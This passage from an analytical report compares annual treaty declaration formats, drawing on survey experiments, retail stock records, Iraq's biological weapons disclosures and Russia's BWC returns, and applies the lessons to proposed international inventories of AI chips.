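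Errors in the first declaration add to those that build up later. If 5 per cent of the first declaration is wrong, 12.4 per cent is wrong after four returns. Officials filing incremental updates do not have to recheck those entries, so a mistake from the first year can remain through several changes of staff.

The formula covers only the entries a state has made, so it leaves out undeclared sites like Fenwick. It also treats every missed change as an accident.

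### Slips in unchanged entries

Of the 1,000 entries in the example, 800 don't change in a given year. If an official retypes them and gets 0.5 per cent wrong, the return contains four changes that never happened. The state also reports 180 real changes, so a reader who compares two returns finds 184 differences, about 2 per cent of them false.

The proportion of false differences is much higher on a list that changes little. If only 1 per cent of 1,000 entries change in a year, the state reports nine of the ten real changes, and retyping the other 990 entries creates about five false ones. More than a third of the differences would then be false, on a list where real changes are rare enough to deserve attention.

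Typing slips do not build up like stale entries if the official works from a clean copy each year, although correcting a slip creates another false change the year after. An official who copies the file electronically makes no typing slips, but also has no reason to read the entries. Typing is probably a smaller source of false changes than different people describing the same thing in different words. Survey researchers have measured how much false change these differences in wording can create.

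### Asking afresh or asking what has changed

Researchers who interview the same people repeatedly face a choice much like the treaty designer's. They can ask each question afresh, or use *dependent interviewing*, which means reminding people of their last answer and asking whether it still holds. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses this method to confirm people's occupations in its monthly survey. If the details of a job have not changed, interviewers ask nothing more about it, so the person's answer is close to ticking "Nothing new to declare".

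Sala and Lynn (2004), in *Measuring Change in Employment Characteristics*, compared the methods in a randomised experiment. They interviewed a national sample of British adults twice, about 17 months apart, and analysed the 434 people who had a job both times. At the second interview, one group answered the original questions again. Interviewers read a second group their previous answers and asked whether these still applied. Among people who described their jobs afresh, 52.8 per cent appeared to have changed occupation, against 23.5 per cent of those who were reminded of their previous answers.

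Because chance decided who heard a reminder, real job changes should have been about equally common in both groups. Much of the gap must therefore come from the method. The clearest sign is in the answers of people who had not changed jobs:

| Characteristic of the job or employer | Number of possible categories | Apparent change, asked afresh | Apparent change, reminded first |
|---|---|---|---|
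| Occupation, in detail | 371 | 37.1% | 0% |
| Occupation, grouped | 76 | 33.0% | 0% |
| Occupation, broadly grouped | 9 | 23.7% | 0% |
| Number of people at the workplace | 9 | 38.4% | 18.9% |
| Type of organisation | 8 | 8.0% | 4.3% |
| Employee or self-employed | 2 | 0% | 0.9% |

The zeros are partly due to the design, since this part of the reminded group consisted of people who said that their earlier occupation still applied. But among people asked afresh, more than a third of those who had stayed in the same job seemed to have a new occupation.

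When an occupation is recorded, the person describes the job, the interviewer types up the description, and an office worker picks a code from a list. Any of them may do their part differently the second time. The same can happen with a BWC return if a laboratory describes its work, a ministry edits the text and somebody translates it. When people in the same job were asked afresh, none appeared to have moved between employment and self-employment, because that question offers two fixed answers. Tick boxes and broad ranges, like the OPCW's bands for chemical output, should therefore produce fewer spurious changes than free text, but they also hide more real ones.

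Sala and Lynn also tried a compromise, in which interviewers asked a third group afresh and then asked whether any difference was real. Apparent change in occupation was 41.3 per cent, between the other two results. For the employer's industry it was 43.2 per cent, no lower than when interviewers only asked afresh. This is a little discouraging for treaty bodies, which often follow the same order, comparing two returns and then asking the state about the differences.

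The result is strong evidence that asking afresh creates false changes. It is weaker evidence on whether a reminder leads to true answers, and Sala and Lynn warn that reminders may only make people's errors more consistent.

### When the earlier answer is wrong

Conrad, Rips and Fricker (2009), in *Seam Effects in Quantitative Responses*, tested this in a laboratory where they knew the right answers. Every week for six weeks, they posted a few dozen people a questionnaire asking whether each person had spent more or less than a stated amount on items such as milk or public transport. After the third and sixth weeks, the participants came in and tried to recall the stated amounts. At the second session, some first heard the answers they had given at the end of the first session.

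Reminding people of their earlier answers reduced false reports of change for items whose amount had stayed the same throughout, but it barely affected accuracy. People who heard their earlier answers were right 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with 8.8 per cent for the others. Most of the earlier answers were wrong, so participants who stuck to them usually repeated a mistake.

Conrad and colleagues also tried to discourage copying by changing the order of the questions. When they asked about one item for all three weeks in a row, participants gave the same answer each week for 48.7 per cent of the items whose amount had varied. Spreading the questions about each item across the session reduced this to 19.4 per cent. Accuracy did not improve and may have fallen slightly, from 13.1 to 10.9 per cent. A redesigned form can make copying forward less convenient, but it won't help an official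 who does not have the facts.

A processing error in a German survey provided a test outside the laboratory. Eggs and Jäckle (2015), in *Dependent Interviewing and Sub-Optimal Responding*, studied 393 households that had said they no longer received a certain welfare benefit. A year later, interviewers wrongly told them they had reported receiving it and asked when the payments had stopped. Only 30.1 per cent objected.

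Some of those who did not object were right not to, because they had forgotten or concealed a payment the year before. Eggs and Jäckle identified these people using government payment records. The reminder was definitely wrong for 280 households, and 64.3 per cent of them did not object.

Fewer errors entered the current record than that figure suggests. Of the households that accepted the wrong reminder, 12.0 per cent then gave the wrong answer about whether they were receiving the benefit now, compared with 1.0 per cent of those that objected. Households chose whether to object, so those that did may simply have remembered their finances better.

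Whether households accepted the false reminder depended on how complicated their benefit history was. Their interest in the interview and their level of education made no clear difference. Among people whose payments had ended one to three months before the earlier interview, 80.4 per cent accepted the reminder, compared with 48.2 per cent of those whose payments had ended at least 14 months before it. People who had gone on and off the benefit were also more likely to accept it. A laboratory that has changed its work several times may therefore be the most likely to approve an outdated description.

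### Whether reminders hide real changes

If reminders tempt people to say that nothing has changed, people who get them should miss more real changes than people who are asked afresh. *Is that still the same?* (Jäckle and Eckman, 2016) looked for this effect in a German telephone survey that interviewed 1,325 people twice, a year apart. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five versions of the questions, four with a reminder and one without. For 96 per cent of the people, they could check the answers on jobs and benefits against official records.

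Answers and records agreed on whether something had changed in 85.4 per cent of cases, with no significant difference between the versions. The errors were concentrated in cases where something had changed. When someone had started to receive a benefit or taken a certain kind of job during the year, the most common answer in every version was that this had already been true the year before. When the benefit or job had ended, more than 30 per cent of the answers suggested that it had never applied.

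Asking people afresh did not reveal more of these changes. It also did worse for benefits and jobs that had continued throughout, because people left out ones they still had. A full re-declaration has the same weakness if an official starting from a blank form forgets a laboratory.

Jäckle and Eckman found no sign that people claimed "no change" to get through the interview faster. Their test may have been too weak to detect a modest difference between the versions, because few of the people they surveyed had experienced a real change. But they also cite a validation study by Lynn, Jäckle and colleagues (2012), *The impact of questioning method on measurement error in panel survey measures*, as evidence that reminders measure change more accurately. They cite other studies showing that reminders reduce false change, including Perales (2014), which examined a survey that switched from asking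 people to describe their occupation every year to asking only about changes.

Question wording affected the answers in some of these experiments. In a set of British face-to-face interviews, more people reported a change when asked "Has this changed?" than when asked "Is this still the case?", but many of them then gave the same answer as the year before. In the German telephone survey, "Has this changed?" produced slightly fewer reports of change. Jäckle and Eckman recommend "Is this still the case?", partly because it led to fewer of these contradictions.

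These findings do not translate directly into error rates for states. Someone on the telephone has a few seconds and relies on memory, while an official has weeks, files and colleagues to ask. However, the official depends on other people for nearly all the facts and may never hear of a change. The evidence on spurious change seems safer to apply to treaties than the evidence on stale entries, because spurious change comes from people rewording their descriptions, and officials do that too. The evidence on stale entries is more of a warning about method. Some wrong text will survive when officials start from last year's return, but not necessarily 64 per cent of it.

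### What shop stock records add

Shops provide a better test of how far a record can drift from reality. A store's computer keeps a running total for each product by adding deliveries and subtracting sales, much as a state adds and removes entries through incremental updates. Staff can check that total by counting what is on the shelves.

In *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, DeHoratius and Raman (2008) examined nearly 370,000 inventory records from 37 stores of one retailer and found 65 per cent inaccurate. Many of the errors were small. Kang and Gershwin (2004) report that about 20 per cent of the records in the same audit were out by six or more items.

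Kang and Gershwin describe how a wrong stock record affects a store's ordering. The computer uses the record to decide when to reorder, so if it shows ten cans on an empty shelf, no order goes out. No delivery arrives that would make staff look at the shelf, and no sale takes place that might reveal the error. A stale entry in a treaty return goes uncorrected in a similar way, since readers don't question an unchanged line.

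The error formula helps to explain how a modern retailer can have so many wrong records. If a store trades on 300 days a year and never counts its stock, a daily chance of 0.35 per cent that a record goes wrong, or about one record in 286, would make 65 per cent of the records wrong by the end of the year. The figure is only illustrative, because real stores do count some of their stock and some errors cancel out, but it shows that small slips matter a great deal when a record changes often.

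A list of laboratories changes much less than a shop's stock. Most countries would rarely add more than ten entries in a year, and the list isn't affected by theft or checkout errors. Stores of nuclear material are more like shops, but each drum has its own tag and an operator has to explain any gap in the material balance. The 65 per cent figure therefore can't be used to predict errors in treaty returns. It does show that records can become badly inaccurate even when the errors lose the owner money and a computer does the arithmetic.

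DeHoratius and Raman also found that differences between types of product accounted for 26.4 per cent of the variation in inaccuracy, and differences between stores for only 2.7 per cent. Differences between states are likely to matter more, because the stores belonged to one company and presumably shared its systems and rules. Still, the result suggests that a treaty body should compare error rates for different kinds of entry, such as buildings and research projects, before blaming particular governments.

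Stock-auditing practices were among the factors associated with more accurate records. This comes from comparing existing records, not from an experiment, so stores with better auditing may also have been better run in other ways. But the direction matches what the formula predicts.

### Working out how much a state has missed

A count corrects the list, and it also allows a treaty body to estimate *u*, which it cannot observe directly. Suppose a state has filed four yearly returns since its baseline and has reported changes to 18 per cent of its entries each year. Inspectors then visit 100 sites at random and find that eight entries are wrong. The calculation has three steps:

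1. The chance that an entry changed unreported in any one year, *cu*, is 1 − (1 − 0.08)^(1/4), or 0.0206.
2. The true yearly rate of change, *c*, is the reported share plus the unreported share, 0.18 + 0.0206, or 0.2006.
3. The share of changes that the state missed, *u*, is 0.0206 ÷ 0.2006, or about 10 per cent.

If reported changes correct older errors, the same eight mistakes imply that the state misses about 13 per cent of changes, a slightly worse record.

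Eight errors in a sample of 100 sites are consistent with a true wrong share of about 4 to 15 per cent. On the basic formula, the state could have missed between 5 and 18 per cent of its changes. If it missed 5 per cent, it could wait four returns between counts and keep the wrong share below 5 per cent, but if it missed 18 per cent, it would have to count after every return. Visiting 400 sites instead of 100 would roughly halve these ranges.

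## What each kind of return gives a state that wants to hide something

A state that lies in its returns chooses which entries to falsify, so the error rates of honest states don't help much in catching it. If it lists 1,000 laboratories and lies about one, inspectors who visit 100 at random have a one in ten chance of visiting that one. They are more likely to start from something that doesn't fit, such as an import record, a photograph or an earlier return. The three kinds of return differ in how much the state has to assert, and so in how much an import record or a photograph can contradict.

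### Three ways to hide a weapons laboratory

Suppose that Arvenia is secretly making biological weapons. It might have done this at Dunmore from the start, while describing Dunmore in its baseline as a veterinary vaccine laboratory. Alternatively, the baseline might have been true, and Dunmore might have switched to weapons in 2025 without Arvenia reporting it. Or the work might be at Fenwick, which Arvenia has never declared. This is what Arvenia would have to assert in its 2025 return:

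| What Arvenia hides | No-change statement | Incremental update | Full re-declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| False baseline at Dunmore | That its earlier declaration still holds | Nothing about Dunmore | That Dunmore makes vaccines, as before |
| Unreported switch at Dunmore | That nothing has changed | Nothing about Dunmore | That Dunmore still makes vaccines |
| Undeclared site at Fenwick | Nothing about Fenwick | Nothing about Fenwick | Nothing about Fenwick |

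If Arvenia's baseline declaration is false, Arvenia must repeat the false account in every annual full re-declaration, with whatever details the form requires, such as staff numbers or output. Inspectors can compare those details with earlier years and with what Dunmore buys. If Arvenia files updates or no-change statements instead, it has to invent the account only once, and inspectors have one old description to work with.

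If Dunmore switched in 2025, Arvenia tells its first lie that year. A no-change statement would be risky because inspectors could disprove it from Cedar's closure alone, even if they knew nothing about Dunmore. A careful liar would therefore prefer an incremental update that reports Cedar's closure and omits Dunmore. Arvenia then looks diligent, and if inspectors later discover the switch, it can claim that its ministry had not heard about it.

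Arvenia would have to lie about Fenwick only if the form also asked it to state that it had no other laboratory of the kind. Designers could add that statement to any of the three forms, so including it is a separate choice from how much of the list a state repeats. A photograph of Fenwick would show that Arvenia left something out and, if the form included the statement, would also contradict what Arvenia declared that year.

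### Whether repetition catches liars

The case for full re-declaration is that a state has to either repeat its old account or change it. Inspectors can test a repeated account against what they have learned in the past year. If the state changes its account, they have two conflicting versions from the same government and can ask which is wrong.

Full re-declaration makes it harder to hide something when the return requires numbers as well as descriptions. Arvenia can describe Dunmore's work as "veterinary vaccines" every year for decades. But if it must also report how much vaccine Dunmore produced and how much raw material went into it, each year's figures have to agree with one another and with suppliers' records.

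A full account also makes omissions harder to excuse, because a state can't claim that a missing fact is in some other document. In March 1998 a panel of experts from 13 countries and the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which had been inspecting Iraq's weapons programmes since 1991, reviewed Iraq's latest declaration on biological weapons. According to UNSCOM's *Letter dated 8 April 1998* (1998), the panel concluded that the declaration should be a "stand-alone" document.

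Under full re-declaration, a state that is hiding something can send last year's return again. Copying would be a fault in an honest state, but here it is a sensible precaution because it gives inspectors no new text to compare. Requiring a full return every year mainly catches states that lose track of their story or have to change it because of outside evidence.

Contradictions are also weaker evidence of deceit than they seem, because honest people produce them too, as when people in Sala and Lynn's experiment described the same job in two ways. Inspectors who treated every discrepancy as a sign of deceit would accuse many governments whose officials had only reworded something.

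A dishonest state could use a full re-declaration to hide a real change among trivial ones. Suppose Arvenia has a list of 1,000 entries and has put up a building that satellites will photograph. Omitting the building would be risky, so Arvenia declares it, but it also rewords 300 other entries. Inspectors who compare the new list with the previous year's will find 301 differences. If they have time to ask about 20, chosen at random, they have about a 7 per cent chance of asking about the building. In an incremental update with five entries, they would probably ask about all five.

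Fixed site codes and tick boxes leave a state less to reword, and experienced inspectors would look at new buildings first. The treaty could also require states to mark the changes in a full list. Arvenia could then hide the building among the other entries only by leaving it unmarked, which would itself be a false statement.

### Iraq's five disclosures

Iraq's declarations on biological weapons in the 1990s are the best-documented case of a government rewriting a false account under pressure. After the Gulf War the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its biological and chemical weapons and longer-range missiles, and to provide a "full, final and complete disclosure" of those programmes. Iraq submitted five such disclosures on biological weapons:

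| Date | What Iraq declared | What had happened since the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| May 1992 | A small defensive research programme | |
| March 1995 | Ten people doing defensive research from 1985 to 1990 | UNSCOM had accused Iraq of making biological weapons, and Iraq had denied it |
| August 1995 | An offensive programme that had produced agents but no weapons | UNSCOM had confronted Iraq with its imports of growth media |
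| June 1996 | A programme that had filled bombs and missile warheads | The general who had run much of Iraq's weapons work had fled, and Iraq had withdrawn the August version |
| September 1997 | Essentially the same as in 1996 | Outside experts had recommended rejecting the 1996 version |

Iraq gave the same false account in its 1992 and 1995 disclosures, almost three years apart, so comparing them would not have exposed it. UNSCOM instead found a contradiction in Iraq's imports of growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria, which far exceeded what its small civilian biotechnology industry could use. In February 1995 UNSCOM told Iraq it had concluded that Al Hakam, a site south-west of Baghdad, was a biological weapons plant, according to an UNSCOM report quoted on the Federation of American Scientists website. Iraq denied this and filed the ten-person version the next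 month.

UNSCOM's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) reports that on 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. Later that month, UNSCOM staff reviewed a draft of Iraq's new disclosure and noticed that it consistently left out information that would have revealed weapons or military involvement. They advised Iraq not to submit it, but Iraq did so on 4 August.

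Three days later General Hussein Kamel, who ran much of the programme, left for Jordan. By 17 August Iraq had withdrawn the disclosure and admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents.

From then on, the differences between versions gave inspectors more to work with. Iraq's figures for the warheads changed repeatedly:

| When Iraq gave the figures | Botulinum toxin | Anthrax | Aflatoxin | Total |
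|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1995 | 15 | 10 | Not mentioned | 25 |
| By October 1995 | 13 | 10 | 2 | 25 |
| 1997 disclosure | 16 | 5 | 4 | 25 |
| Suggestion in July 1998 | 5 | 16 | 4, apparently unchanged | 25 |

The total stayed at 25, although the figures in every other column changed. UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999) traces the 25 to one document, which mentions the "integration" of 25 warheads without clearly referring to biological ones. UNSCOM thought that Iraq had reached the number for each agent by deduction, and Iraqi officials seem to have been adjusting those numbers to fit a fixed total.

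The last change came after UNSCOM sampled buried warhead fragments in 1998 and laboratory tests found traces of anthrax from at least seven warheads, when Iraq had declared five. Iraq then suggested swapping the figures for anthrax and botulinum toxin, which contradicted three years of accounts from the people who had filled and destroyed the warheads.

Iraq changed its bomb figures in a similar way. It lowered the total from 166 to 157 after producing a diary that mentioned the destruction of 157 bombs. It took all nine from the count of aflatoxin bombs, which went from 16 to seven.

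Inspectors also compared disclosures on different subjects. Iraq had previously declared the biological bombs and warheads as chemical ones, so its new account also contradicted its chemical figures. In 1992 it had declared 89 missiles destroyed, when it had destroyed 83. UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had inflated the number to hide that it was making its own missile engines. An inspector who checked only whether the missile figures stayed the same from year to year would have missed this.

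Rewriting the whole account also gave Iraq a chance to withdraw admissions. Its 1996 disclosure described field trials of biological bombs, which its scientists, a veterinary surgeon and other workers had explained to inspectors in detail. Iraq later denied that the trials took place. The 1996 disclosure also described a device for spraying bacteria from helicopters, which Iraq mentioned only briefly in 1997. Under the IAEA's silence rule, an admission stays in force until the state expressly corrects it, whereas a full re-declaration can leave it out, and readers will notice only if they have kept the old version.

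Inspectors kept the old versions of Iraq's full disclosures, and UNMOVIC, the UN body that replaced UNSCOM, went back to them when it drew up a list of unresolved questions after inspections resumed in 2002.

Iraq disputed the charge that it was playing for time. *A Factual Report about Iraq's Implementation of its obligations*, which puts the Iraqi case, presents the 1996 disclosure as the result of a year of drafts that took account of all of UNSCOM's comments. Commenting on drafts can bring out facts. The Iraq Inquiry, a British investigation into the 2003 war, records that UNSCOM found "serious deficiencies" in a draft from November 1995. In discussions the following January, Iraq produced new documents and disclosed that it had intended to fill weapons at Al Hakam.

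But a dishonest government also learns from each comment what inspectors already know. UNSCOM strongly suspected that Iraq had used such information in its July 1995 draft, because Iraq appeared to have adjusted its production figures to account for the missing growth media.

A contradiction can show that an account is wrong without showing what is true. Iraq told UNSCOM that it had destroyed most of its records in 1991 and that its figures for how many bombs it had filled with each agent were guesses, so some of the changes in its account may have come from poor memory. In 1999 UNSCOM still had no confidence that Iraq had destroyed all its biological weapons. After the 2003 invasion, American-led search teams found no stocks of them.

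### Russia's returns on the Soviet programme

In 1992 Russia admitted that the Soviet Union had violated the BWC. CISSM (2019), a research centre at the University of Maryland, notes that this is the only time a superpower has admitted breaching a post-war arms control treaty. Members had just added Form F, on past programmes, to their returns, so Russia had a regular place to explain what the Soviet programme had been and what had become of it. In its compliance reports, the United States has long called Russia's later returns unsatisfactory on this point.

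The choice of return matters least when the dispute is about an incomplete baseline declaration. A government that has left out what happened to a weapons plant can keep the same gap by ticking "Nothing new to declare" every April or by sending the full text again. Other members would learn more only if it wrote a fuller account, and the BWC gives them no power to demand one. UNSCOM, by contrast, could reject a disclosure and require Iraq to write another.

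Outsiders often cannot read the returns, so they must judge such a dispute from what each side says about the other. The United States has not only criticised the returns but also, according to RFE/RL, accused Russia in a compliance report of "continuing to maintain" an offensive programme. Russia declared its strict adherence to the convention the next day. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2021) called a similar American finding "groundless speculation" that lacked conclusive evidence.

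Public evidence doesn't settle whether Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme. UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019), by Filippa Lentzos, found no independently verified public reporting that any state was running one, but governments may hold evidence that they have not published.

Russia makes a similar complaint about American returns, objecting in a statement carried by Embassy Life that they leave out US biological projects abroad and the money spent on them. But TASS's *Russia suggests adding data on biosecurity outside country to confidence-building measures* reports that Russia has proposed adding such work to the forms. This weakens the charge of concealment, since it suggests that the existing forms do not clearly cover this information.

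An older example is harder to explain by the wording of the forms. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed American biodefence research that came close to the treaty's limits. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) cites diplomatic sources as saying that the United States had not reported the work in its annual returns. Rissanen could not check this because the returns were not public.

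Members who suspect a false return have to investigate with their own resources. They can ask for a formal meeting of all members, but only two such meetings have been held, in 1997 on a Cuban accusation against the United States and in 2022 on Russian accusations against Ukraine and the United States. They can also complain to the Security Council, as Russia did in 2022, but any of the five permanent members, including Russia and the United States, can veto an investigation. The Trench's *The BTWC Confronting False Allegations And Disinformation* concludes that the 2022 procedures did little to resolve either side's concerns.

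UNSCOM had far better access in Iraq than Russia agreed to give, so these two cases don't show that rewritten disclosures catch liars while yearly forms fail to. By October 1995 UNSCOM had flown more than 860 surveillance missions over Iraq, and its inspectors had visited Al Hakam more than 20 times in about six months. It could also question Iraqi scientists and ask foreign suppliers for their records. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Russia agreed in September 1992 to open its non-military biological sites to unlimited visits but left visits to military sites for working groups to consider.

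In neither case did the format change while everything else stayed the same. Iraq submitted full disclosures throughout, and it changed its account when UNSCOM found the imports, when Hussein Kamel fled and when the laboratories reported their results. The record therefore supports only the limited claim that successive full accounts are useful once outside evidence has forced a state to abandon its first account, because each new version gives inspectors more to test. Until then, a state can repeat a false account as easily as a true one.

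### Silence, a tick or a signature

A state can convey the same falsehood by leaving something out, ticking a box or signing a statement, but other states can accuse it of different things in each case. Omissions are the hardest to prove deliberate, and they count as false statements only where a rule says what silence means, as under the Additional Protocol but not on the BWC cover page.

Some agreements deal with this by requiring states to report even when they have nothing to declare. Under the 2011 Vienna Document, each participating state in Europe, Central Asia and North America must send the others a yearly calendar of the military activities that it has to announce in advance, or notify them that it has none. The U.S. State Department (2025) found that Russia, the Kyrgyz Republic and Uzbekistan sent neither in 2024. It counted this among their failures to meet their commitments,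 which it could do without finding an unannounced exercise.

A state that refuses to file leaves nothing for others to contradict. Uzbekistan hosted a joint exercise with India in April 2024. If it had sent a notice that it planned no such activity, other states could have compared the notice with the exercise, although the exercise may have been too small to count. Russia has not supplied yearly data on its forces since December 2021, and said in 2024 that it was responding to states that had stopped applying the rules to it. The State Department acknowledges that the missing data makes it hard to judge Russia's conduct.

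A ticked box is a positive statement, but its wording may let a state hide something and still claim to have told the truth. If Dunmore had been making weapons since before the baseline, Arvenia could tick "Nothing new to declare" and argue that this was literally true, since the work was not new. Arvenia could not make that argument if the box said "Our earlier declaration is still correct and complete". This stronger wording would also need only one tick, so it would be no more work for honest states.

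A signature puts a person's name on the statement, which matters most under domestic law. The British government can prosecute someone who knowingly gives false information about a chemical plant, but no court can try a state for misleading a treaty body. The person who signs may also not know the truth. After Hussein Kamel fled, Iraq's government told UNSCOM that he had ordered technical staff to hide information from the inspectors and from Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister who had been dealing with them. Whether or not this was true, it let Iraq abandon a formal declaration without admitting that its leaders had lied.

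Whether a return is legally required matters more than how the state marks it. States under the Additional Protocol and the CWC have a legal duty to declare, so a deliberate omission is itself a breach. Iraq had a similar duty under Security Council resolutions. In August 1998 it argued that UNSCOM must either prove that Iraq still had banned weapons or declare that Iraq had met its obligations. UNSCOM refused because the Council had required Iraq to disclose and UNSCOM to verify, and because Iraq controlled access to the most important information.

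BWC returns are politically but not legally binding. According to Rissanen, Britain acknowledged in 2002 that this had hurt the returns. If Arvenia ticked the wrong box on its return, it would break a political commitment. Another member would need evidence of the weapons work at Dunmore to accuse it of violating the treaty.

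## Choosing a return for AI chip inventories

As of late 2026, no treaty requires states to declare their AI chips to one another, though governments collect some related information at home, for example through export licences. Anyone designing a return for chip inventories can draw only on researchers' proposals and an American rule for companies that apparently never took effect.

### What the proposals ask states to declare

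The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit AI training and track chips. States would have to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

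Each state would give the coalition's technical staff a register of its clusters within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. The register would show each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, the connections between them and, where available, their serial numbers. The state would then supply "an updated and accurate register" at least every 90 days.

That wording most naturally calls for a full re-declaration, since the state supplies a register and not a list of changes. But the article on registers does not specify whether states must restate unchanged chips, or what staff should assume about a chip missing from a later register. A state could send only the changed lines and argue that it had updated its register. States could also misunderstand the requirement, as CWC members did with a clearer rule.

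Between registers, a state would have to announce any planned chip transfer at least 14 days ahead and get the technical staff's approval. Broken and surplus chips would count as working until the staff certified their destruction, a rule much like the IAEA's for closed reactors.

The baseline would probably still be incomplete after 120 days. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to find clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day and clusters of more than 100 by day 100, but they allow two years for the smallest. States would therefore keep adding clusters that had existed all along, and readers would mistake them for new ones unless the form also asked when each cluster began operating.

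The same paper describes a less demanding route to the treaty, in which the United States and China first exchange confidential yearly disclosures that include the locations and capacities of data centres. Other countries might volunteer how many large data centres they have. These returns would list sites but not chips.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues do not specify a format or interval for declarations. They propose that companies declare the high-end chips they own and how they use them, once the chips number in the thousands. They think a registry of individual chips would make checking easier but is not strictly necessary. Inspectors could trace random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction.

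Other proposals concern who should keep the information and how to check it. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests that national regulators collect reports on how data centres are used, and that an international agency monitor the national systems. *ohgood a coordination body for compute governance* proposes an international non-profit body that registers chips and their owners. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart compare physical inspections, which could begin immediately but require access to data centres, with features in the chips that would confirm their location remotely.

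An inventory would be only part of such an agreement. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's paper pairs chip tracking with checks that the tracked chips are not being used for large-scale training. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues think that within a few years states could verify rules on what data centres compute, if they made a serious effort to install special hardware and build a data centre that both sides trust. Chips are a good place to start because, unlike data and algorithms, they are physical objects that can be counted.

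### The American rule of 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which also collects American chemical firms' returns, proposed a reporting rule for large AI developers in September 2024. President Joe Biden had directed the Commerce Department by executive order to collect this information. The rule would have applied to anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or who acquired or developed a cluster with fast connections between its machines and a capacity of more than 10^20 operations a second.

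An H100 can perform about 10^15 16-bit operations a second, so the cluster threshold corresponds to about 101,000 H100s, or half as many if one counts the faster 8-bit operations. This is thousands of times higher than the threshold in MIRI's draft. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the limits at the time.

Reports would have been due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. A company would have sent a short notice of its activities in the past quarter and its plans for the next six months. The bureau would have replied with detailed questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an unclear one.

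The baseline already existed for some companies because the bureau had sent a compulsory survey in January 2024 to those it believed were developing the largest models. The bureau chose incremental updates, so these companies would have had to report only additions and changes.

The proposal was less clear about what a company should file when it had nothing to report. The introduction describes a no-change statement, in which a company affirms that it has "no additions, updates, or changes" since its last report. The legal text describes a nil return, in which the company affirms that it has had "no applicable activities". Those activities are training a very large model and acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a very large cluster.

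Suppose a company bought a cluster of 120,000 H100 chips in February 2025, reported it on 15 April, and then ran it without training any model above the limit. According to the introduction, the company would still have to file every quarter. Under the legal text, running an existing cluster is not an applicable activity, so the company would affirm on seven quarterly dates, from 15 July 2025 to 15 January 2027, that it had no applicable activities, and could then stop.

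After that, the company could sell half its chips without filing anything, because a sale is not an applicable activity either. Unless the bureau asked about departures in its follow-up questions, the legal text would have produced a record of chips arriving but not leaving, which cannot serve as an inventory.

The bureau estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies. That is more than 60 times its estimate for an ordinary chemical plant's full annual form. The total covers questions about model testing and security as well as clusters, so the chip inventory would have accounted for only part of it.

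The AGORA database of AI policies lists the rule as neither enacted nor finalised in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), which is based on a copy from November 2024. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the instruction that the rule was meant to carry out.

### "No change" at a data centre where 2,250 chips have changed

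Calvania, a third invented state, has 40 data centres with 25,000 H100 chips each, a million in all. During one year, eight sites add 5,000 chips each, and operators replace 9 per cent of the original million because they have failed or worn out. At the end of the year Calvania has 1,040,000 chips.

The 9 per cent and the eight expansions are assumptions, and several results below depend on them. A treaty body could measure both from its first two full lists. None of the 40 sites would have reached the American threshold, even after expanding, unless fast connections joined several of them.

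Take the Marlow data centre, one of the 32 that did not expand. Its operator replaced 2,250 chips with new ones of the same type:

| What the return asks about Marlow | Start of the year | End of the year | Is "no change" true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location and owner | Same | Same | Yes |
| Number of chips | 25,000 | 25,000 | Yes |
| Capacity, in H100 chips | 25,000 | 25,000 | Yes |
| Serial numbers | 25,000 | 22,750 of the old ones and 2,250 new ones | No |

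Marlow's manager could honestly tick "no change" on a form that asks about capacity, but the same tick would be false on a form that asks for serial numbers. If the replacements were twice as fast as the originals, the site would still have 25,000 chips, but its capacity would have risen to the equivalent of 27,250 H100 chips, so the tick would be false for capacity too.

If a treaty offers a no-change statement, the statement should specify what has not changed, for example "no change in location, owner or capacity". The box on the BWC cover page can be less specific because it refers to a whole form. But in a chip inventory, one form may contain a line that changes once in five years and thousands that change every month.

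### What each return would contain

Calvania can file at two levels, a site list with one line for each data centre and a serial list with one line for each chip. An incremental update of the serial list can report a replacement in one line that gives the old and new serial numbers.

Suppose also that operators fail to report a tenth of the changes, the same guess as in the earlier error formula:

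| | Full re-declaration | Incremental update | No-change statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines in the site list | 40 | 8 | None, but the statement is false |
| Lines in the serial list | 1,040,000 | 130,000 | None, but the statement is false |
| Listed chips that are no longer there | Close to 0 after a fresh count, 9,000 if copied from the running record | 9,000 | 90,000 |
| Chips in the building but not on the list | Close to 0 after a fresh count, 13,000 if copied from the running record | 13,000 | 130,000 |

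The number of lines matters much less for chips than for laboratories, because nobody would type the list. At 100 characters a line, Calvania's full serial list is a file of about 100 megabytes. Software on the servers can usually read the chips' serial numbers, so a fresh list of the installed chips may take little more work than an update. But staff would have to scan spare and broken chips in storerooms by hand.

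Software does not remove every error. If a fault garbled one serial number in a thousand in the new list, about 900 unchanged chips would seem to have left Calvania and about 900 unknown ones to have arrived. Each garbled number would differ from the original by only a character or so, and a check digit, a last character calculated from the others, would catch most of them. The data centre would then correct many of these errors before sending the list.

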